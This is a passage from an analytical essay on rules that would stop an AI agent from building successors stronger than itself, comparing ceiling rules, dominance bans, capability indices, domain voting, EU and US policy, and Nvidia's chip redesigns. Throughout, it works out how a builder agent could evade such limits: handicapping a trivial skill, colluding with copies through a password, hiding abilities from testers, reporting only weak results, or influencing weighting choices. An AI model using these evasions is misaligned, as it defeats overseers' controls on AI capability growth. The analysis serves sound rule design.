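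Test scores also contain random errors, so a workable rule needs a margin. Without one, the ceiling rule would forbid almost every exact copy. If the errors in ten domains are independent, a copy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher than its builder in all ten. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the margin must be about 7 points in each domain for a copy to pass 95 per cent of the time. With that margin, a successor that is really 3 points better in all ten domains, or 7 points better in only one, passes about half the time.

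Under the dominance ban, a margin makes a small shortfall count as a tie. With a margin of 5 points, the successor that scored 95 in programming and 55 in persuasion ties with its builder in persuasion and beats it in programming, so the ban now forbids it. If the builder lowers the successor's persuasion score by one more point, the ban permits it again. The margin therefore sets a minimum size for the handicap, but the builder can still meet that minimum by completely removing a skill that nobody needs.

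### Ranking systems by imitation

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) proposes an ordering that needs no list of domains. It builds on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation, but lets any system take the place of the human.

To compare A with B, the experimenter tells a copy of B that it will talk to either another copy of B or a copy of A, with equal odds. If the partner is A, it is told to imitate B. Afterwards, B guesses which of the two it talked to. A ranks at least as high as B if B guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A ranks strictly higher if it passes this test and B fails it when the roles are swapped. The idea is that a system that can convincingly imitate B can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can judge.

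This "Turing ordering" avoids the problem posed by buddy environments. An agent in a buddy environment does not know which action brings the reward, but A knows it has to imitate B and can reproduce B's habits, including its mistakes. The ordering also does not rely on a list of domains that someone could split or merge, and the system asking the questions can test abilities that no regulator has thought of.

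This ordering handles a deliberately lowered score less well. Suppose the builder talks to the generalist, which can imitate it in everything except reciting the alphabet backwards. The builder asks for the alphabet backwards in a fraction r of conversations. The builder always guesses correctly in those conversations and is right half the time in the others, so its probability of success is 1/2 + r/2. With ε = 0.05, the generalist ranks at least as high as its builder if r is at most 10 per cent. In that case it ranks strictly higher, because the builder cannot imitate the generalist's greater abilities. A dominance ban based on this ordering would then forbid the generalist, which is an improvement on the same ban with a list of domains.

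The builder asks the questions in this experiment, and it is also the agent the rule is supposed to restrain. A builder that wants permission to build the generalist can ask for the alphabet every time. The generalist could also reveal itself on purpose, or the builder's copies could agree on a password. In each case the builder recognizes the impostor, so the two systems are incomparable and the ban permits the successor.

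The tolerance is arbitrary here too. Mitropolsky does not know what the right ε is and suggests it may depend on the length of the conversation. A longer conversation leaves more time for a question about the alphabet, so the verdict may change even though neither system has.

The definition does not imply that any two agents are comparable, although Mitropolsky also states that they are. If one system knows only Basque and another knows only Welsh, each would recognize the other immediately, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. The ranking should also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a modified experiment, in which the questioner can consult a fresh copy of itself. The proof also covers only agents that sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third system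 and whose own imitations do not depend on what came earlier in the conversation. The post reports no results yet from tests between current AI models.

### Definitions in law and policy

In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. This definition is so demanding that a ban based on it would not cover a machine that only equaled the best human poet, even if it far surpassed humans at everything else. Good used the definition to predict that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. That argument only requires the machine to be superior in one domain, machine design.

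The EU's AI Act uses a comparison between AI models to identify which may pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model must match all of those capabilities or only some. If it must match all of them, the definition works like dominance, except that a tie also counts, and a model that leads in biology but lags in programming falls outside it. If one capability is enough, the definition works like a ceiling. The standard also rises whenever someone builds a more advanced model.

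The Code of Practice is much more specific. Appendix 2.2 sets out when a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
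- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or circumstances of use that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

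The benchmark condition is a ceiling rule, since a model fails it with one clearly higher score. But only benchmarks relevant to the risk count, so a model can be better at arithmetic or poetry and still pass. This avoids much of the ceiling rule's excessive strictness. The condition on other known differences covers some abilities that the benchmarks miss, but not those the company has not noticed.

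Appendix 2.2 deals with measurement error through two margins that have opposite effects, and it doesn't quantify either. The negligible margin of error helps a model that scores slightly too high. But companies must also allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which counts against a model whose scores are only just low enough.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the company must know enough about how it works. If the company skips parts of the assessment because a new model is similar to its reference, the new model presumably cannot qualify through assessment as the reference for the next one, which prevents small permitted increases from adding up. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete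 the skipped parts of the assessment.

A model that fails these conditions is still legal, but the company has to do more work, such as arranging for independent experts to test it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies are also exempt from publishing certain safety summaries for models that pass. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. The company can assess the large one thoroughly and apply the result to the smaller ones if they have similar safeguards.

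US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

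The "broad range" wording resembles a weakened form of dominance. Lacking one skill no longer exempts a system, which removes the easiest way for a generalist to avoid coverage, but the summary does not specify how many domains make a broad range. The threshold is also uncertain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe a system that exceeds human cognition, whereas the sponsors' summary includes one that only matches it.

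The summary also covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach this level, which is a sensible way to handle removable handicaps. Applying this to successors would mean comparing what each system could do after a small change, so the generalist would gain nothing from forgetting the alphabet. But it is hard to decide how much retraining, or how many new tools, still count as an easy modification.

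A separate part of the bill sets a ceiling by listing six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Unlike the ceiling rule for successors, this list does not depend on how capable the builder is, so a stronger builder gains no additional freedom.

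The drawback is again that such a rule may forbid a great deal. Del Schlangen points out in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason opinion piece against the bill, that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw systems already in use. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to ban only future superintelligence, though supporters could reply that existing systems with these abilities are dangerous too.

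### A chip designed to fall below one threshold

American export controls on computer chips included a rule that applied only when all its conditions held. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that met two thresholds at once. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

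Nvidia's A100, then a leading chip for training AI models, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16 × 312 = 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a variant called the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link that ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. Cutting the link speed by a third took the chip outside the restriction, even though it was as fast as an A100 on any job that fitted on a single chip.

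Unlike a dominance ban, the rule used fixed thresholds instead of a comparison with a builder. But it had the same weakness, because a shortfall on one measure excused any level of performance on the other. In October 2023, the bureau brought the rule closer to a ceiling by dropping the condition on data exchange. A processing performance of 4,800 was now enough by itself to trigger the rule, and so was 1,600 if the chip had enough performance per square millimeter. Nvidia told investors that the revised rule covered the A800.

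Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed below the new limits on processing but could read its memory faster than the H100, the company's much more powerful chip for other markets. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. In April 2025, according to Nvidia, the government began to require licenses for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed, its speed of data exchange or a combination of the two.

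The A800 also supports the earlier suspicion that engineers working under a dominance ban would learn to design around it. Nvidia's engineers designed up to the limit, which is ordinary commercial practice, and openly complied with the rule as written.

### Verdicts on the four test successors

The verdicts change considerably with the choice of domains. The table lists the harmless and dangerous versions of the narrow planner separately. Its last column applies the ceiling rule to four dangerous abilities: attacking computer networks, designing weapons, manipulating people and automating AI research.

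| Successor | Dominance ban, all environments | Ceiling rule, all environments | Ceiling rule, Turing ordering | Ceiling rule, dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for train timetables | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for network attacks | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Generalist | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
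| Fast copy | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits if tests are untimed |

Under the Turing ordering, the ceiling rule permits a successor if the builder can imitate it without detection. The calculator and both planners cannot hold a conversation, so they can only guess who their partner is. The builder therefore passes automatically, and the rule permits all three. That is fine for the calculator, but the planner that attacks networks is dangerous even though it cannot converse.

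The short list of dangerous abilities gives the best results, but those results depend on how broad each definition is. The EU's list of 14 capabilities includes long-range planning in general, which could rule out the timetable planner as well. Breaking into networks is a narrower domain and separates the two planners correctly.

The fast copy passes in every column because none of these comparisons has to account for speed. Leike and Hutter's environments wait for the agent's next action, and Mitropolsky explicitly leaves aside how long a system takes to answer. The Code of Practice handles speed better because the circumstances companies should consider under it include access to computing power that lets a model work faster. A copy that runs 100 times as fast could therefore fail the condition on other known differences even if all its benchmark scores stay the same.

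The short list permits most tools, so it also largely avoids a side effect of the full ceiling rule, which makes a quantilizer more likely to choose the dangerous plans that remain. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans, the best 25 are dangerous and q is 0.05. If the list excludes 23 of the 25, the agent chooses from the best 5 per cent of the remaining 977, or about 49 plans, two of which are dangerous. The chance of a dangerous successor is then about 4 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under the dominance ban. Removing a trivial skill would no longer get the 23 excluded plans past the rule. To pass, a redrafted plan would have to reduce every listed ability to the builder's level or hide it from the testers.

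## Ranking systems by one overall score or by a vote across domains

Comparing two systems domain by domain often leaves them unranked. A capability index avoids this by reducing each capability profile to a single number. Every pair of systems can then be compared, and "not stronger" again means "equal or weaker". Under an index limit, an agent must not build a successor whose index is higher than its own.

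The simplest index is a weighted average of the domain scores. If every weight is positive, a successor that dominates its builder has a higher index, and a successor that is no better in any domain doesn't. An index limit therefore forbids everything the dominance ban forbids and permits everything the ceiling rule permits. It differs from those two rules only for incomparable successors, where the weights determine how many points gained in one domain make up for a point lost in another.

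### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose the builder again scores 60 in both programming and persuasion, and a successor scores 80 and 45.

| Weights (programming, persuasion) | Builder's index | Successor's index | Index limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 60 | 62.5 | Forbids |
| 40%, 60% | 60 | 59 | Permits |

The successor counts as stronger if programming has more than three sevenths of the weight, about 43 per cent, and as weaker if it has less. No fact about either system determines which weights are right. For the earlier successor that scored 95 and 55, the threshold is only 12.5 per cent, so most people's weights would make it stronger. But in any incomparable pair, either system can be ranked higher by putting nearly all the weight on a domain in which it leads.

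Changing the units of a score has the same effect as changing its weight, so doubling every difference in persuasion scores doubles the weight of persuasion. Test scores have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. Their scores don't show that the first person is 50 per cent better at mathematics.

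### Weighting every possible task

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an index that needs no list of domains. It averages a policy's value over all computable environments and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), for example with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

The sum runs over every environment ν. V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in that environment, between 0 and 1 as before. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a buddy environment with a long description can no longer prevent a ranking by itself. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and researchers have treated it as a formal ideal of intelligence.

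The weights depend on the reference machine, because an environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. Suppose AIXI is defined for one machine and takes some first action. Leike and Hutter choose a second machine that gives weight 1 − ε to a single environment, in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under the second machine, this AIXI scores at most ε, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε.

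The converse holds for ordinary agents. For any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, some machine gives it a score within ε of the maximum. That machine puts almost all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward once the agent departs from it.

With ε = 0.001, every policy in the first construction scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. A successor that took the same first action as its builder and was then far better at everything would score at most 0.001 higher.

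One could insist on a natural reference machine, for instance by requiring that short programs can translate between it and some standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that for their rigged machines, at ε = 0.001, about ten extra bits are enough to translate in one direction. In the other direction, the translation's length grows with the complexity of the favored policy, so the requirement would exclude machines rigged for a complicated agent but not one rigged for an agent that does nothing. It would also remain unclear which machine is the standard. Leike and Hutter report that a 2010 attempt to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

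The score is still meaningful once somebody has fixed the machine. But the choice of machine then determines the ranking, as the choice of weights did for two domains, and an agent with any influence over that choice could have almost any successor declared weak.

### Letting the domains vote

A vote across domains uses no weights. The system that scores higher in more domains counts as stronger. More generally, a rule can forbid any successor that leads in at least k of d domains. With k = 1 this is the ceiling rule, and with k = d it is the dominance ban, apart from ties. A majority rule is about halfway between them.

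Majority voting can, however, go round in a circle. Consider three systems with these scores:

| System | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A majority vote across domains can fail to rank three systems. For example, A might beat B in domains 1 and 2, B might beat C in domains 1 and 3, and C might beat A in domains 2 and 3. Each system would then be stronger than one rival and weaker than the other. If abilities are independent, three random systems compared in three domains form such a cycle one time in 18.

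Cycles weaken a rule against building stronger successors because an agent can follow a cycle and gain a little at each step. Suppose a builder scores 60 in each of three domains, and a majority rule applies to each successor in turn.

1. The builder makes a system that scores 59, 59 and 95. It loses two domains by one point each, so the rule permits it.
2. That system builds one that scores 58, 95 and 94, which again loses two domains to its maker.
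3. The third successor scores 95, 94 and 93. It too loses two domains to its maker, but it is far above the original builder in all three.

Majority voting also ignores the size of a lead. In the first step, a system that is 35 points ahead in one domain does not count as stronger because it is one point behind in each of two others.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A different voting method might avoid cycles, but a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 limits what is possible. Applied to AI systems, it concerns any method that turns the rankings from a finite list of domains into one overall ranking. Two requirements seem modest:

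- Unanimity: if every domain ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence: the order of A and B overall depends only on how the domains rank A against B, and not on any third system.

Arrow showed that with three or more systems, the only methods of combining domain rankings that always satisfy two conditions are dictatorships. The conditions are that a system ranked above another in every domain also ranks above it overall, and that the overall order of any two systems depends only on how each domain orders those two. In a dictatorship, one domain decides every comparison in which it ranks one system above the other, regardless of the other domains. If that domain were programming, a rule based on this method would test only programming.

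Each alternative has a drawback. Majority voting satisfies both requirements but does not always produce a ranking. The theorem does not apply to a weighted average, because it uses the size of each lead, but this brings back the problem of units. Methods that award points for places violate independence, which an agent can easily exploit. Suppose a successor beats its builder in two domains of three and loses the third. With one point for each win, it leads by 2 to 1. The builder then makes two weak systems that are worse than itself in every domain but better than the successor in the third. If the four systems get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place in each domain, the builder has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and the successor 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, so the builder now ranks above the successor although neither has changed.

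### Comparing agents with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem has a way out if there are infinitely many voters. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses it to compare agents by letting environments vote. Each environment votes for the agent that collects more total reward in it, or for a tie. A collection of winning sets of environments, called an ultrafilter, decides the election. It must meet four conditions:

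- The empty set does not win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The environments common to two winning sets form a winning set.
- For every set, either it or the set of all remaining environments wins.

Agent A is more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more than B form a winning set. The conditions guarantee that exactly one of "more", "less" and "equal" applies to each pair. They also exclude cycles. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, A beats C wherever the two sets overlap. By the third condition, that overlap is also a winning set, so A is more intelligent than C. Majority voting doesn't meet this condition. In the example above, domains 1 and 2 form a majority and so do domains 1 and 3, but their overlap, domain 1, does not.

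On a finite list of domains, every ultrafilter is a dictatorship, as Arrow's theorem implies. With infinitely many environments there are also "free" ultrafilters, in which no single environment decides the result. Mathematicians have proved that these exist and that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the result, so a regulator could watch a successor outperform its builder in a million environments and learn nothing about which of them counts as stronger.

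The verdict also depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. Alexander accepts this and regards different choices as measures of different kinds of intelligence. That is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but it leaves a rule about successors with the same choice still to make. Alexander also proves that an agent that behaves like A in some environments and like B in the rest ranks exactly equal to one of the two. A successor that copied its builder in a winning set of environments and acted like a much better system everywhere else would therefore count as the builder's equal.

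Alexander also has a result that bears directly on mild optimizers. It concerns a version of an agent that, much like a satisficer, stops trying once its total reward reaches a fixed amount. If environments never give negative rewards, this version never ranks above the original but may rank equal to it. If the two rank equally, a ban on stronger successors would let the version that stops trying build the original, which never stops.

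### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For real systems, an index is more useful the more closely abilities move together. If one number predicted every domain score, all reasonable weights would give the same ranking. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of this kind. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

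predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three jointly so that the predicted scores fit the observed ones. It can then compare models that took different tests, provided enough other models link the tests.

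The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. When the index first appeared, each 5-point gain roughly doubled the length of tasks that models could complete. At that rate, a rule that limited a successor to its builder's score, plus 2 points for measurement error, would allow a successor that could complete tasks about a third longer than its builder could.

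Epoch AI makes its estimates jointly, so adding other models can slightly shift a model's index. This is similar to the failure of independence in place-counting methods. Epoch AI also guards against developers who report only their best results. An agent under an index limit would have the opposite incentive, to report only its successor's worst results.

Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in individual domains. Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists an index of 156 for that model, the same as for an Anthropic model released that month, but Gemini scores 51 per cent on chess puzzles and the Anthropic model 21 per cent. The ranking of two leading models can also depend on the domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads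 by 167 to 164 on the software engineering index. If Fable had built Astra, a limit on a successor's strength would have forbidden it if based on the overall index but allowed it if based on the software index.

### What a single factor leaves out

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those from different categories. Part of the correlation comes from differences in the models' ages, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. In the bell-curve model used earlier to estimate how often two systems are incomparable, a correlation of 0.73 would still leave about 60 per cent of random pairs incomparable across ten domains.

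Factor studies measure how much of the variance between models a single score can reproduce. Most use principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 19 language models with results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and for 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time. Krakauer compares this with the 66 per cent that Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 among 591 models, and with 40 to 60 per cent for batteries of human intelligence tests.

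Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of newer benchmarks, including video, games and computer use, and the first component captured only about half the variance.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, without time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
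| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | About 50% |

The differences probably come largely from the choice of tests, since five well-known academic benchmarks overlap more than chess, video and office work do. *ADELE technical blog* notes that other studies disagree even about the number of factors. One study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while another found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out many aspects of ability.

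The unexplained spread in scores is larger than it looks from these percentages, because variance is a squared quantity. If one factor explains 77 per cent of the variance in a domain, the standard deviation among models with the same overall level is still 48 per cent of the original. If the factor explains half the variance, the figure is 71 per cent.

In Epoch AI's study, the remainder contained one further component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively poor at very hard mathematics and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same lead in software across most generations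 of Claude, although the deficit in mathematics may be shrinking.

Krakauer found a different pattern after removing the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative. The correlations averaged −0.24, but subtracting a nearly equal-weighted sum from five scores makes the remainders add up to about zero, which alone produces an average of about −0.25. The average is therefore not in itself evidence of specialization. The two clusters are more informative, although the link between mathematics and science largely disappeared in a smaller comparison within one period. Krakauer also suggests that general ability has begun to split up, because the first factor's share fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among models released from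 September 2024. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models and, as Krakauer acknowledges, cannot establish a second factor.

Some definitions of general AI try to capture breadth as well as level of ability. As Krakauer describes it, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. The proposal builds on a theory of human intelligence that places several broad abilities beneath the general factor. An average alone would not ensure this breadth, because a high score in one ability can make up for the lack of another.

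An overall measure can also hide change in its parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research, but finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

### Would the correlation survive an index limit?

Companies built the models in all these studies to be good at many things. An agent under an index limit would choose successors for a different purpose, so the correlation may not hold for those successors.

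Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why AI abilities tend to improve together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for that work. Current benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

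This difference determines whether an index limit works. In a deep world, a successor with the same index as its builder could not be much better at attacking computer networks, so the limit would work well. In a contingent world, an agent could neglect the abilities it does not need in a successor and put the effort into the one it does. Claude's uneven profile is weak evidence for the contingent view, as are developers' heavy investments in specialized training data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an older and clearer case. It was superhuman at one game and could do nothing else, so at least some abilities can be separated completely. It is still uncertain whether this applies to abilities that seem to need broad knowledge, such as manipulation or weapons design.

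Selection would matter even if the correlation held. In the bell-curve model with ten equally weighted domains and a correlation of 0.73, successors whose index equals the builder's still vary in any one domain, with about half the standard deviation of the whole population. If a quantilizer with q = 0.05 ranks these successors by one domain, those it selects will on average be one population standard deviation above the mean in that domain. The best of 1,000 would be about 1.6 above it. The quantilizer's advantage is moderate, which reflects its usual limit on optimization. An agent that designs a successor from scratch is not confined to this population.

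### The gap in an index limit

The easiest way to evade the dominance ban is to make the successor worse than its builder in one trivial domain. Limiting the successor's index to the builder's prevents this. Suppose there are ten equally weighted domains and the builder scores 60 in each, for an index of 60. A generalist that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in a trivial one has an index of 81, so it is not allowed. To stay within the limit, the successor must lose a point in some domain for every point it gains in another.

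But the builder can choose which domains lose points. A successor that scores 100 in network attacks and about 55.6 in each of the other nine domains has an index of 60, so a modest loss elsewhere allows a perfect score in the dangerous domain. At the extreme, a system with 100 in six domains and 0 in four also passes. Each domain on the list that is irrelevant to the task makes this easier, because the builder can give up 60 points there without hurting performance on the task.

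If the index omits a dangerous domain, a builder can improve its successor in that domain without giving up other capabilities to stay under an index limit. Epoch AI notes that the tests behind its general index, the ECI, include almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it had to add 34 to produce a separate cybersecurity index. A successor could therefore become much better at attacking networks with little or no change in its general ECI. Some models have a cybersecurity score but no general score, because they have too few general benchmark results. An index limit would have to forbid systems without a general score, or a builder could avoid the limit by leaving its successor untested.

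One fix is to give high scores extra weight. If the index is the fourth root of the average fourth power of the scores, a builder with 60 in every domain still has an index of 60, but the successor with 100 in network attacks and 55.6 elsewhere has an index of about 66, so the limit forbids it. The limit still allows the narrow planner, which scores 100 in one domain and 0 in the rest, because its index is 56. With a higher power, the limit would forbid the planner, but it would also forbid the calculator, which scores 100 in a different domain and 0 in the rest.

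An overall score can distinguish specialists in different domains only if it weights the domains unequally. If a planner scores 100 in network attacks and 0 elsewhere, its weighted average exceeds its builder's score of 60 only when network attacks have more than 60 per cent of the weight. No second domain can also have more than 60 per cent, so a single average cannot rank both this planner and a similar specialist in weapons design above the builder. A separate index for each domain could identify both, but that is the ceiling rule applied to a short list of dangerous abilities.

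How often a quantilizer would use this gap depends, as before, on its base distribution. In the example with 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.05, the best 25 were dangerous. Suppose 22 of them build systems with a higher index and the other three build specialists with an equal or lower index. The index limit removes the 22, so the agent chooses among about 49 plans, three of which are dangerous. The chance of a dangerous successor is then about 6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under the dominance ban.

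This comparison may make the index limit look better than it is. Engineers rarely handicap a system without a reason, but they often build specialized ones, because these are cheaper to train and run. A program that is excellent at breaking into networks and mediocre at everything else would be an ordinary product for a company that tests its clients' network defenses. Such a company's base distribution could give the gap a high probability even if nobody there was trying to get around a rule.

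### Verdicts on the four test successors

The table assumes ten domains, none of which measures speed, and the builder scores 60 in each. The calculator and both versions of the narrow planner score 100 in one domain and 0 in the others. The third column of verdicts gives 70 per cent of the weight to network attacks and divides the rest equally among the other nine domains.

| Successor | Equal weights | Majority vote | 70% on network attacks | Legg–Hutter score or free ultrafilter |
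|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Permits | Permits | Permits | Depends on the choice |
| Planner for train timetables | Permits | Permits | Permits | Depends on the choice |
| Planner for network attacks | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Depends on the choice |
| Generalist | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on the choice |
| Fast copy | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |

Equal weights and majority voting handle the generalist and the harmless tools correctly, which neither the dominance ban nor the full ceiling rule did, but both miss the planner that attacks networks. In the last column, whoever chooses the reference machine or the ultrafilter can get either verdict on any successor except the fast copy. The fast copy always ties with its builder because the two behave identically in every environment.

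Adding speed as an eleventh domain would not be enough to stop the fast copy. If its speed score rose from 60 to 100, its average across the eleven equally weighted domains would rise by 3.6 points, and the limit would forbid it. But the builder could offset this gain by lowering the copy's other ten scores by 4 points each. The copy would then pass, although it would be 100 times as fast and only slightly worse in every other domain.

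## Limiting only the ability to build further AI

An index limit lets a builder offset a gain in one domain with losses in others. A research limit is narrower and applies only to the ability to create more capable AI. An agent may not build a successor that is better at this than the agent itself.

The case for this rule starts from Good's 1965 prediction, which depends only on a machine surpassing humans at designing machines. If the danger comes from AI systems that build systems even better at building AI, limiting that ability might be enough to prevent it.

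### Chalmers's argument

One objection to Good's "intelligence explosion" is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can rise without end. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument can do without intelligence altogether. It needs some capacity G, some capacity H that people care about, and three premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G.
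2. We can create a system that has more G than we do.
3. G and H are correlated, so that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

Unless something interferes, G then grows from one generation to the next, and H grows with it. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some kind of reasoning. Most of the capacities people worry about, such as the ability to create weapons, do not amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they were correlated with a capacity that does.

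The value of a research limit depends on whether the premise of self-amplification holds. If each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, G will be more than ten times its original level after 25 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, G never rises more than about 21 per cent above its original level. A research limit therefore prevents a great deal of growth in G in the first case but very little in the second.

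The limit forbids the step described by the premise that a builder can create something with more G than itself. If no successor may exceed its builder in G, no later descendant can exceed the original agent in G. Whatever a descendant builds, the original agent could in principle have built itself. H can still rise, but only as far as a builder with the original level of G can raise it, so the limit replaces an explosion with a single jump. That jump may still be large, as with AlphaGo, which played Go far better than the engineers who built it.

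Chalmers's correlation premise supports a limit on AI-building ability much less than it supports the explosion argument. The argument needs only that raising G also raises H. The limit works only if H cannot rise much while G stays the same. The premise does not imply this, and AlphaGo is again a counterexample, since it had no ability to build AI.

Even when AI research ability and persuasion are strongly correlated, systems with the same research score can differ widely in persuasion. In the earlier bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.73 between domains, the standard deviation of persuasion among such systems is 68 per cent of the population's. If a quantilizer with q = 0.05 ranks them by persuasion, those it selects will on average be 1.4 population standard deviations more persuasive than their research score would suggest. Under an index limit over ten domains, the corresponding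 figure was 1 standard deviation.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic already watches for this ability. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

**Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.

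**Acceleration.** The company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Automation of research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

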